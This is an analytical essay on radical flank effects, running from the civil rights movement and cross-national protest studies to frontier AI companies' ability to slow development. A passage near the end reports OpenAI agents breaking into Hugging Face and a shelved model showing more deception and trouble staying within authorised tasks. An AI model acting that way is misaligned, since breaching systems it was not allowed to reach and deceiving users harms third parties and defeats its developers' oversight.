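The Voting Rights Act of 1965 is often credited to the SCLC's campaign in Selma, Alabama. On 7 March, state troopers beat marchers on a bridge there in front of television cameras. President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress a voting rights bill ten days later.

Johnson had decided to seek a voting rights law before the Selma campaign began. In a recording published by American RadioWorks, he later told King that he "started out on this voting bill last November, right after the election." Johnson had reasons to claim credit, but a memorandum the Justice Department sent him in December 1964, setting out the options, supports his account. The Selma campaign probably determined how soon the bill came and how strong it was.

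In January 1965, Johnson advised King to find the worst case of discrimination against Black voters and publicise it on radio, on television and in churches. According to the transcript, Johnson said this would help with what "we going to shove through in the end." He was asking his moderate partner to put more pressure on Congress. Johnson was more an influential ally than a reluctant target, and the SCLC was both the moderate partner and the source of the disruption.

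Malcolm X tried to act as a radical flank. He spoke in Selma in early February and told King's wife, Coretta, that white people might listen to her husband more readily if they saw the alternative. He was assassinated later that month. There is no good evidence that his visit influenced Johnson, who already wanted the law.

### Riots, Chicago and the housing laws

The riot in the Watts district of Los Angeles began five days after Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act, and 34 people died. Johnson told a former CIA director that the country was on "powder kegs in a dozen places" and that the government had to provide housing and jobs. By this measure, disruption did more harm than in 1963.

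By 1966, Congress had become less willing to make concessions. Johnson's civil rights bill that year would have banned discrimination in selling and renting homes. The House passed a weakened version, but in September the Senate twice failed to reach the two-thirds majority needed to end a filibuster, voting 54 to 42 and then 52 to 41. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader whose support had been decisive in 1964 and 1965, opposed the housing section as unconstitutional. The earlier laws had barely affected white northerners, but many of them believed this one would affect their neighborhoods and the value of their homes.

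The NAACP's lobbyist, Clarence Mitchell, could still reach Johnson directly, as their call in the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *Lyndon B. Johnson and Clarence M. Mitchell Jr. on 15 February 1967* shows, but neither man controlled the votes. A shortage of partners therefore does not explain the defeat.

King met a similar difficulty in Chicago. In the summer of 1966, the SCLC led marches through white neighbourhoods to demand open housing, and white crowds threw stones at the marchers. There had been a riot on the West Side in July, and King threatened to march into Cicero, a suburb notorious for racial violence. Mayor Richard Daley's administration began talks with the movement on 17 August, and two days later Daley obtained a court order restricting the marches. On 26 August, city officials, banks and the real estate board made several promises about fair housing, with no timetable or means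 of enforcement, and King called off the Cicero march. A CORE leader thought the deal worthless and led a smaller march into Cicero. Daley was under pressure and had a famous partner in King, but his voters included many of the white residents who opposed the marches.

In the November elections, Republicans gained 47 seats in the House. The war in Vietnam and rising prices also hurt the Democrats, so the riots don't explain the whole loss. The following July, days after a riot in Newark and days before a larger one in Detroit, the House passed a bill against inciting riots and refused to debate spending $40 million to kill rats in poor neighbourhoods. Omar Wasow's research, which connects violent protest to Republican votes, suggests that the longer-term damage was larger.

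Congress banned housing discrimination in April 1968. Black Agenda Report quotes the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates calling this law "a direct response to the riots" that followed King's assassination on 4 April. The dates only partly support this, because the Senate had already ended the filibuster on 4 March and passed the bill a week later. The House had been delaying but approved the Senate's version on 10 April, while troops were still in Washington. The riots, or grief at King's death, may well have hastened the final vote. The Act was also a mixed concession, since it criminalized crossing state lines to incite a riot and gave the housing department little power beyond conciliation.

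### How far the four conditions held

The table gives a judgement for each episode. "Able" refers to the body whose consent was necessary for the concession.

| Episode | Pressure | Able | Willing | Acceptable partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter registration, 1961–62 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Foundation money |
| Kennedy's bill, 1963 | Yes | Yes, to propose it | From May or June | Yes, but Kennedy doubted their control | Bill sent to Congress |
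| Civil Rights Act, 1964 | Yes | Yes, with Republican votes | Yes | Yes | Strong law |
| Voting Rights Act, 1965 | Yes | Yes | Yes, before Selma | Yes | Strong law |
| Housing bill, 1966 | Yes | Yes | President yes, enough senators no | Yes | No law |
| Chicago, 1966 | Yes | Largely | Weakly | Yes | Vague promises |
| Housing law, 1968 | Yes | Yes | Narrowly | Yes | Law with weak enforcement |

Pressure and moderate partners were present nearly throughout, and concessions varied mainly with the federal government's willingness to make them. This pattern supports the claim that elite receptivity matters. It is weaker evidence that a moderate partner is necessary, because there was no episode in which pressure and willingness were present without a partner. The judgement that Congress had become willing by 1968 is also partly circular, because it rests mainly on the votes it is meant to explain.

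Choosing the wrong radicals is another possible mistake. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, tests a similar list of conditions with the NAACP as the moderates and the Black Panthers as the radicals. The Panthers formed in October 1966, too late to have helped bring about the laws of 1964 and 1965. According to Morgan, Haines also included the Panthers among the radicals whose actual or threatened violence had prompted legislation. The possible radicals for the 1964 and 1965 laws are the Nation of Islam, the crowds of 1963 and 1964, and the more confrontational members of the movement itself.

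### Other explanations for the laws

Segregation embarrassed the United States in its competition with the Soviet Union, especially in newly independent countries in Africa and Asia. Johnson told King that passing the 1964 Act was perhaps his greatest achievement in foreign policy. Using yearly data from 1948 to 1997, Jon Agnone found that Cold War constraints on Republican presidents in the 1950s created opportunities for Black protest, though this finding concerns how often people protested rather than what they won. The Cold War made officials more sensitive to pictures from Birmingham, but it had been going on for sixteen years by June 1963, so it can't explain on its own why Kennedy acted then.

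Northern votes have the same limitation. Black migration had made Black voters important in several large states, and Kennedy wanted a high turnout from them and from white liberals in 1964. But he also needed white southerners, which had been a reason to move slowly until May 1963. The 1964 election matters more for the next law because it gave Johnson large majorities in Congress.

The civil rights bill had cleared the House Judiciary Committee with Republican support in October 1963, so Kennedy's assassination cannot explain why there was a bill, though it may have helped the bill pass. On 25 November, Johnson told King that the bill "hadn't even passed the House" and that he would not let up (*Lyndon Johnson and Martin Luther King, Jr. on 25 November 1963*, University of Virginia Press). Karabell argues in *The Turning Point for a Reluctant White House* that Kennedy's determination that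 autumn allowed Johnson to make civil rights his priority within hours of the assassination.

The most serious rival explanation for the concessions is the SCLC's own disruption. In 1961 and 1962, King joined a long campaign in Albany, Georgia, where the police chief arrested marchers without visible brutality. The campaign won little, and Kennedy proposed no major law. Kennedy was president, and the same moderate partner and the Nation of Islam were active, during both the Albany and Birmingham campaigns. Birmingham also had an Easter boycott, a police force that attacked children on camera, and a riot. Only the riot came from people more radical than King, and it happened after the merchants had settled. The historian David Garrow argues that King chose Selma because he expected its sheriff to react as Connor had in Birmingham.

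Statistical studies tend to support the importance of protest, but they don't isolate the effect of radicals. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) describes a study that found almost 50% more federal anti-poverty spending in counties where the movement had been active, and more spending where there was more activity. Olzak and Ryo's *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* (2007) found that a wider range of tactics among Black organisations made a desired policy outcome more likely. A positive radical flank effect would produce this result, but so would lawsuits working on judges and boycotts working on merchants, without fear of one group leading anyone to settle with another.

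The radicals' contribution differs from law to law. Fear of militants probably made the White House act sooner in the spring of 1963, since officials said so to one another at the time, but the SCLC's marches had created the crisis and might have produced a bill without that fear. Radicals were also active at the time of the Voting Rights Act, but the president already intended to make that concession. After 1965 the radical flank was larger and more frightening, but it is hard to find a federal civil rights law that it helped pass, apart from the one the House approved in April 1968.

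## What studies across many movements show

The idea of a radical flank effect owes much to the civil rights movement, so that movement is poor evidence of how often the effect occurs. Studies that compare many movements are better evidence because they include movements nobody would have chosen to illustrate the effect. In an early comparison, William Gamson studied a random sample of 53 American protest movements from 1800 to 1945. According to Chenoweth and Schock, he found that moderate organisations were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones were pursuing the same interests. Jack Goldstone later reanalysed the data and concluded that the political context mattered more than the characteristics of the groups.

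### Armed groups beside nonviolent campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mass nonviolent campaigns in the NAVCO dataset that sought to remove a government, end foreign rule or secede between 1900 and 2006. They counted a campaign as having a violent flank if an armed wing emerged from it and killed at least one opponent, or if a separate armed group was active in the same country. They counted it as a success only if it achieved all its aims within a year of its peak, and treated partial successes as failures.

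Of the 48 campaigns with a violent flank, 46% succeeded, compared with 60% of the 58 without one. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The success rate was 41% where the armed group came from within the campaign and 53% where it was separate. Chenoweth and Schock then ran ten models with different controls, such as democracy, population and decade. The estimated effect of a violent flank was negative in all ten but statistically significant in none.

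The researchers found a clearer link with participation. After adjusting for the country's population, campaigns with a violent flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one. Larger campaigns succeeded more often. When the researchers added participation to the model, the estimated harm from a violent flank fell from about 15 percentage points to 3. Much of the harm, if it is real, may therefore come from fewer people taking part, although this model covers only 80 campaigns.

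The study does not measure whether the target was willing to concede or whether a moderate partner was available. Chenoweth and Schock found that the effect did not depend on democracy or state capacity, but they measured capacity with an index of national power, which is a poor guide to whether a dictator can safely share office. Every campaign also demanded that the target give up power or territory, so the concession cost, C in the decision rule, was close to everything the target had.

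Two of their case studies bear more directly on the claim about elites. In the Philippines, communist guerrillas had been fighting since 1969 when an unarmed movement rose against President Ferdinand Marcos in 1983. Wealthy and middle-class Filipinos feared the communists, and American officials built ties with the democratic opposition before abandoning Marcos in 1986. Burma also had armed rebels when millions protested in 1988, but its closest foreign partners kept supporting the regime, which used the rebellions to justify killing unarmed protesters. Unlike the Philippine opposition, the Burmese protesters had almost no powerful people to win over.

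The comparison fits the claim, but Chenoweth and Schock conclude that the guerrillas had no net impact in the Philippines, because Marcos also used them to justify repression. They found no clear evidence in any of their four case studies, which include two periods in South Africa, that violent groups had created the crisis that moderates then resolved.

Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, ran regressions on part of a later version of NAVCO, which follows campaigns year by year. Tompkins defined a radical flank as a violent group pursuing the same goals as a mainly nonviolent movement. Governments were more likely to repress movements with such a flank, and did so more harshly. Fewer people took part after the repression, but the campaign's overall progress did not necessarily suffer. These results suggest that radicals can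 make a target less willing to concede. Tompkins treats repression as a consequence of the flank, so the study doesn't show how receptive governments were beforehand.

### How an average can hide opposite effects

Suppose, using invented numbers, that radicals raise moderates' chance of success by 20 percentage points where the four conditions hold and lower it by 20 points where they do not. A researcher studies 200 campaigns, 100 where the conditions hold and 100 where they do not. Half the campaigns in each group have a radical flank, and those without one succeed 50% of the time.

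| | With radicals | Without radicals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions hold | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | +20 points |
| Conditions do not hold | 15 of 50 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | −20 points |
| All campaigns | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0 |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that radicals make no difference, although they changed the outcome of 20 campaigns. The average also depends on what share of campaigns meet the conditions. If only a quarter did, the average effect would be −10 points, even though radicals would still help in that quarter.

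An average effect near zero is therefore compatible with both the claim about elites and the possibility that radicals never matter. To tell them apart, researchers have to divide the cases by a condition and compare the effects between the groups. They should choose the condition in advance, because someone who tests twenty irrelevant conditions can expect about one to look significant by chance.

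Comparisons of this kind also need a lot of data. A rough calculation from Chenoweth and Schock's figures gives a 95% margin of error of about 19 points, so the true difference could be anything from 33 points of harm to 4 points of help. Splitting the campaigns into two equal halves and comparing the effect in each would double the margin to about 38 points, and even the 40-point gap in the invented example would barely exceed it. Chenoweth and Schock did not find that democracy or state capacity changed the effect, but with margins this wide, that is weak evidence that the effect is the same everywhere.

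### Moderates who can hold their followers back

Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, tested a condition similar to part of the partner requirement. They argue that terrorism on the fringe of a nonviolent campaign makes a government fear a wider armed conflict. That fear gives the government a reason to strengthen the moderates, but only if the moderates can keep their supporters from joining the violent groups. Belgioioso and colleagues expected campaigns with a hierarchy and a central leadership to be better at this.

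One study used NAVCO's records of 109 campaigns between 1946 and 2006, a total of 307 campaign-years. A year counted as having fringe terrorism if groups with the same broad goals as the campaign carried out at least three attacks. "Substantial gains" ranged from a policy change or the start of negotiations to complete victory. Campaigns made such gains in 46% of the years with fringe terrorism and 36% of the years without it. Hierarchy alone made little difference, as hierarchical campaigns made gains in 40% of their years and other campaigns in 37%.

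The combination of terrorism and hierarchy mattered much more. A hierarchical campaign with a 30% chance of substantial gains in a year without terrorism would have an estimated chance of about 90% in a year with it. For a campaign without a hierarchy, the chance would rise only from 30% to 33%.

The first of these effects is suspiciously large. Hierarchical campaigns and fringe terrorism each account for about 31% of the campaign-years, so if the two were unrelated, only about 29 campaign-years would have had both, and a few unusual campaigns could strongly influence the estimate. The result also depends on the definition of "radical." Belgioioso and colleagues found no similar pattern for riots or for NAVCO's broader measure of radical flanks. They explain that only organised violence makes a government expect a war. That is plausible, and they had argued that terrorism differs from riots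 in this way, but it means the result doesn't obviously apply to less organised or less violent radicals.

Belgioioso and colleagues checked that attacks came before concessions within the same year, so the order of events is more certain than in most of this research. Their data on hierarchy are relevant to whether a partner can end the pressure, but do not show whether the government was willing to deal with that partner or how receptive it was in other respects.

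Albania illustrates their argument. In late 1990, after crowds had attacked police officers and public buildings, the communist leader Ramiz Alia warned of anarchy. Moderates formed the Democratic Party that December and condemned the violence. Alia met its leaders and promised multi-party elections. However, the recent fall of communist governments across eastern Europe gave Alia another strong reason to compromise. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the moderate Tamil parties were badly organised, and the Tamil Tigers, an armed group, displaced them. The result was a decades-long civil war, which the government won.

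### Divided movements and the strength of the flank

A government may find an acceptable partner more easily when it can choose among several organisations. In *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, Cunningham (2011) compared states' concessions to self-determination movements, using new data on how divided each movement was. Divided movements received concessions at a much higher rate than united ones, and the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to receive them. But concessions to united movements seemed to settle disputes more effectively.

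Cunningham's explanation resembles the bargaining logic of the radical flank effect. In a summary of her later research published by Zeringue (2015), she writes that states can choose which factions to work with and use concessions to strengthen moderate ones. Those factions often struggle to prove that they will keep a bargain and to fend off challengers from their own side. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013), she argues that these problems also make civil war more likely. Division within a movement may therefore give the state more partners but leave each one less able to deliver its side of a bargain.

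A divided movement may have no radical flank, since its parties may all be equally cautious. Cunningham's results show that targets concede more often when they have several groups to choose from, but they do not show that targets concede because they fear the radical ones. Her book *Inside the Politics of Self-Determination* (2014) also measures the number of divisions within the state, which bears on receptivity. States with a moderate number were best able to accommodate movements and avoid civil war. This fits the earlier distinction between disagreement among leaders and too many vetoes.

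The size of the radical group may matter as much as its existence. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper, argues that weak radical flanks help a movement by making its centre look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and provoke a backlash. It examines two radical groups within the Israeli settlement movement, Gush Emunim and the Hilltop Youth. The flank helped to expand Israeli control of the West Bank when it was weak, in 1967–1983 and again from 1997. When it was strong, in 1990–1996, it hurt the settlers' reputation and election prospects and hindered the spread of settlements.

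The paper calls this analysis a plausibility probe, a first check on whether a theory deserves fuller testing. The analysis covers one movement and does not measure elite receptivity separately. Receptivity probably changed too, because for most of 1990–1996 Israel had a Labor government that was negotiating with the PLO and was less sympathetic to the settlers.

A stronger flank raises D, the target's loss from disruption, but lowers q, the share of the disruption that a deal with the moderates would remove. Suppose that D is 4 and q is 0.9 for a weak flank, 10 and 0.6 for a medium one, and 20 and 0.15 for a strong one. The deal is then worth 3.6, 6 and 3 to the target. Under the decision rule, a target that would lose 4 by settling concedes only when the flank is of medium strength. Radicals may therefore help most when they are strong enough to worry the target but too weak to take over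 the movement.

### Regulators with room to decide

A study of American hydropower is the most direct test of whether the target's position changes the effect. In *The Radical Flank Revisited*, Grandy and Hiatt (2023) examined 778 applications for hydroelectric licences between 1987 and 2019. Environmental and fishing groups opposed many of these projects. Grandy and Hiatt counted newspaper reports of protests as radical tactics and formal objections to an application as moderate ones. They considered a radical flank present if an application attracted both, which happened at some point for 12% of applications. They measured how long each licence took, since regulators eventually approved nearly all the projects.

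The study compares regulators by their discretion, or freedom to interpret and apply the law. Federal regulators issue the licences, but states can delay them or add conditions. Some states have passed laws protecting private property that restrict what their environmental agencies can do. Grandy and Hiatt used an index of these laws to measure discretion and split their data at the median.

| Regulators' discretion | Estimated effect of a radical flank on licensing time |
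|---|---|
| High | 90% longer, or about 1,526 days |
| Low | 33% shorter, or about 560 days |
| All cases | No statistically significant effect |

The overall result here hides opposite effects. Grandy and Hiatt argue that the public blames regulators who have wide discretion for what they decide, so protests threaten these regulators' reputations, and they can limit the damage by conceding to the formal objectors. Regulators with little discretion can say that the legislature left them no choice. Legislators find it easier to dismiss the whole movement as extreme when some of its members are protesting.

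Formal objections without protest slowed licensing where regulators had little discretion, probably because the law required regulators to consider them. Adding protest seems to have weakened this effect. Grandy and Hiatt found the same general pattern when they measured discretion by the number of state agencies involved in licensing, assuming that each agency had more discretion when there were fewer of them.

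Discretion roughly measures regulators' ability to concede, but it also affects the pressure on them, because regulators with more freedom receive more of the blame. The study can't separate these two conditions, and it doesn't measure whether officials sympathised with the objectors. Its measure of a moderate partner is also weak, because a formal objection shows that someone used the official channel, not that regulators negotiated with them or that they could call off the protests. Objectors who wanted better protection of fish, rather than no dam, may not have wanted a delay.

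The low-discretion result rests on few cases, about 22 if 12% of the 187 applications in that half of the data faced both tactics. It is still hard to attribute the result to protesters choosing controversial dams, because controversial dams should take longer everywhere, and the dams in these cases took less time.

### Gupta's conditions

In 2002, the political scientist Devashree Gupta proposed a list of factors that decide whether a radical flank helps. In Rooney's account of the list, the first two factors are necessary for any flank effect, and the other three determine whether it is positive or negative. The table matches each factor with the closest test among these studies.

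| Gupta's factor | Closest test | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| The movement is divided | Cunningham | More concessions to divided movements |
| Outsiders recognise the division | Chenoweth and Schock, comparing armed groups inside and outside a campaign | A somewhat higher success rate when the armed group was separate, but too few cases to be confident |
| Moderates can and do set themselves apart | None | Untested across movements |
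| The target is vulnerable | Grandy and Hiatt | Radicals helped where regulators were more exposed to blame |
| The concession is cheap for the target | None | Untested together with radical flanks |

Gupta's reasoning about the last three factors is close to the claim about elites, but the list omits two things. Gupta's factors concern what the target would lose by granting a concession, but not whether it has the authority to grant one, which some of the regulators had through their discretion. They also omit the moderates' control over their followers, the factor for which Belgioioso and colleagues found the largest effect. No study in this group measures pressure, ability, willingness and an acceptable partner separately and then tests them together. Rooney's test covers a single successful movement, so it cannot show what happens when one of Gupta's factors is absent.

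### Which movements enter the data, and why radicals appear

These datasets include only campaigns that grew large enough for researchers to notice. The version of NAVCO that Belgioioso and colleagues used includes only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants. If radicals frighten people away so early that a campaign never reaches that size, the harm doesn't appear in the data. Neither do cases where a government settles with moderates before a mass campaign begins, which is what a preemptive concession should look like. Lists of self-determination movements have a similar bias toward highly mobilised and violent ones. Leaving out these cases could therefore make radicals look either more or less useful than they are.

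Radicals may also appear because the moderates are already failing. Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that small campaigns may turn to violence to make up for their size, in which case the violence did not make them small. They chose their case studies partly to avoid this problem, but it remains in the South African case, where they attribute a strong negative effect to violence between 1952 and 1961. By their own account, the African National Congress formed its armed wing only after police had killed 69 people at Sharpeville and the government had banned the organisation, so its nonviolent campaign was in serious trouble before the armed struggle began.

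The opposite bias can arise if radicals become bolder when they sense that a government is weak, because their attacks would then precede concessions the government was about to make anyway. Belgioioso and colleagues reduce this risk by controlling for the campaign's size and duration and the severity of repression, but they have no direct measure of a government's private willingness to compromise.

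Most of this evidence also comes from conflicts very different from a protest outside a company. A dictator facing a mass uprising may lose power, freedom or life, while an executive facing a blockade may lose some sales and a good reputation. Belgioioso and colleagues' argument depends on fear of civil war, which a road blockade is unlikely to produce. A blockade is also less likely to provoke the kind of repression Tompkins studied, so the possible benefit and harm should both be smaller.

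The protesters Grandy and Hiatt studied are a closer comparison, although they targeted a public agency that could delay a company's project with little harm to itself. Grandy and Hiatt also cite a 2015 study by Hiatt and colleagues of climate activists and oil and gas companies. When protests coincided with congressional hearings, companies became less likely to concede to the radicals and more likely to respond to the moderates. This fits the claim as it applies to companies, but the moderates in that study had backing from Congress.

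## How much an AI company in a race can concede

A frontier AI company that slows down may lose customers, investors and researchers to a competitor that carries on. This loss is L in the decision rule. The regulators in Grandy and Hiatt's study had no competitors, so an agency that delayed a dam did not risk another agency approving it first.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes AI leaders who increasingly think progress may have to slow but believe no company can risk slowing down alone. The 1,224 staff who signed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also mention this pressure. But a company that preferred not to slow down would give the same explanation, so we need other evidence of how much companies can concede.

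### Two companies that would both rather slow down

Suppose that companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race, with invented numbers for what they earn. Each company earns 10 if both move at the same speed and nothing goes wrong. A company that slows down alone loses L = 4 to its rival. Racing also risks accidents, which could bring lawsuits or a crackdown on the whole industry, so each company that races lowers A's and B's expected earnings by k = 3 each.

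| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| **A races** | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both companies prefer slowing together, which gives them 10 each, to racing together, which gives them 4 each. But A gains 1 by racing whatever B does, because it gets 11 instead of 10 if B slows and 4 instead of 3 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race. In general, racing protects a company from losing L but lowers its payoff by k, so it races whenever L is greater than k. It ignores the harm its racing does to the other company and to everyone else.

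The next table assumes that B races and shows how A's choice changes with its circumstances.

| Case | Change | A slows alone | A races too | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 3 | 4 | Race |
| A has a comfortable lead | L falls to 1 | 6 | 4 | Slow |
| Safety wins A staff and customers | L falls to 2 | 5 | 4 | Slow |
| A thinks racing is less dangerous | k falls to 1 | 5 | 8 | Race |
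| A thinks racing is more dangerous | k rises to 6 | 0 | −2 | Slow |

A company that is ahead can agree to slow down somewhat, but slowing down shrinks its lead. If it is three months ahead, it can give up a few weeks with little loss, but a six-month delay would put it behind.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible companies win staff and customers, which he calls the "Race to the Top." He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

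This evidence comes from Amodei's own experience of hiring, and it concerns practices that a company can adopt without falling behind. A researcher may well choose an employer that studies its models' risks carefully, but it is less clear that customers would choose a company whose models were six months older. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. Amodei also admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic has to stay in front for others to copy it, it cannot give up much of its lead.

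### Why the companies do not simply agree

If A and B slowed down together, neither would lose anything to the other. But each would still gain 1 by secretly breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to check on each other and a penalty larger than 1.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose such an arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions:

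1. Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
3. Developers agree to pause if any model fails tests run by a single auditor.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

American competition law complicates the middle two. According to Lawfare, an agreement is the key element of a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, so a company that pauses on its own raises little concern. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from even demonstrably beneficial cooperation. Unilateral pauses therefore carry the least antitrust risk, but they also put a company at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

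In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on the subject. The first step is to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic would do without waiting for others. The second is for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress. Amodei writes that some forms of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

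### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Three frontier AI companies have written conditions about their rivals into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, so that it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards." OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm." Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's.

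Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a broader condition. Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Google explains that some of these measures protect society only if all the relevant companies take them.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. A 2024 revision allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. TIME reported that the company now promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In the new policy's introduction, Anthropic argues that if one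 developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe."

A slows down alone when it has a comfortable lead or thinks racing is very dangerous. Anthropic's two conditions match these cases, but Anthropic requires both, so its promise is more cautious than the payoff table would suggest.

The companies wrote these policies before the delays of autumn 2026, which shows that they had already planned for rivals' conduct rather than only citing it later as an excuse. But each company judges for itself whether its condition holds. Anthropic's leaders could decide that they no longer lead the race just when slowing down becomes expensive.

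A promise to slow down whenever rivals did would help more with the dilemma. OpenAI's clause instead lets the company weaken its safeguards when a rival is careless, without requiring it to strengthen them when a rival is careful.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have given up alone

In July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a narrower pause, covering only "parts of" its frontier development. The pause did not stop OpenAI from competing, since it released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, within weeks.

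OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. This was a real concession, but a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and OpenAI might have held it back if it had faced no rivals or protesters.

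Anthropic announced two concessions on 30 November. The first concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow. For a law covering every company, he proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between the two periods to the pressure on companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals.

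Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects on alignment and related problems. The delay did not cost Anthropic any current revenue because it did not affect the models the company already sells.

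Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates how much time the concessions would gain. His median estimates, given below, assume that the waiting periods continue as AI takes over more of the research.

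| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same modelling, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they explain how Amodei can call the delay substantial while others consider it minor. Amodei compares it with Anthropic's lead, whereas Lifland asks how much later dangerous AI would arrive. A concession can therefore set a company back considerably in the race without achieving much of what the people who asked for it wanted.

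Outsiders also cannot tell how much Anthropic changed its plans. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought that a whistleblower would expose such a deception. Anthropic says that it transferred staff and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Those changes are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle, but both claims come from the company itself.

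### Whether a 14-day wait is trivial

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by how little Anthropic had offered. He had compared Amodei's September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic trains six more generations of Claude before losing control of them. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, and he suspects that six is too high an estimate.

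Lifland, who also wants a much longer slowdown, calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique. His estimates are lower than Häggström's 84 days. The two mainly disagree about whether a small first step deserves any credit.

Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait until rivals do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. In the payoff table, he treats k as enormous. With L at 4, A slows down alone if k exceeds 4, and one might expect a company that takes its own warnings seriously to put k well above that.

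However, the table assumes that each company that stops racing removes its own share of the danger. If a single careless company is enough to cause a catastrophe, A reduces the danger only a little by dropping out. One reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic on these grounds. A company might see an 80% chance that things go well if it quickly develops the most powerful AI itself, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely.

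This comparison leaves out how the company's presence affects everyone's speed. Suppose its staying in the race makes every company hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, to 70% if it gets there first and 50% if a rival does. If w is the chance that it gets there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.7w + 0.5(1 − w), or 0.5 + 0.2w. Dropping out gives 0.6, so staying is better only if w is above one half. The argument for staying therefore applies to a company that is both safer than its rivals and likely to win, and more than one company may believe this about itself.

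### Amodei's case against a full pause

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He does think that more time would now be useful. In the September essay, he argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can teach them a great deal. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels.

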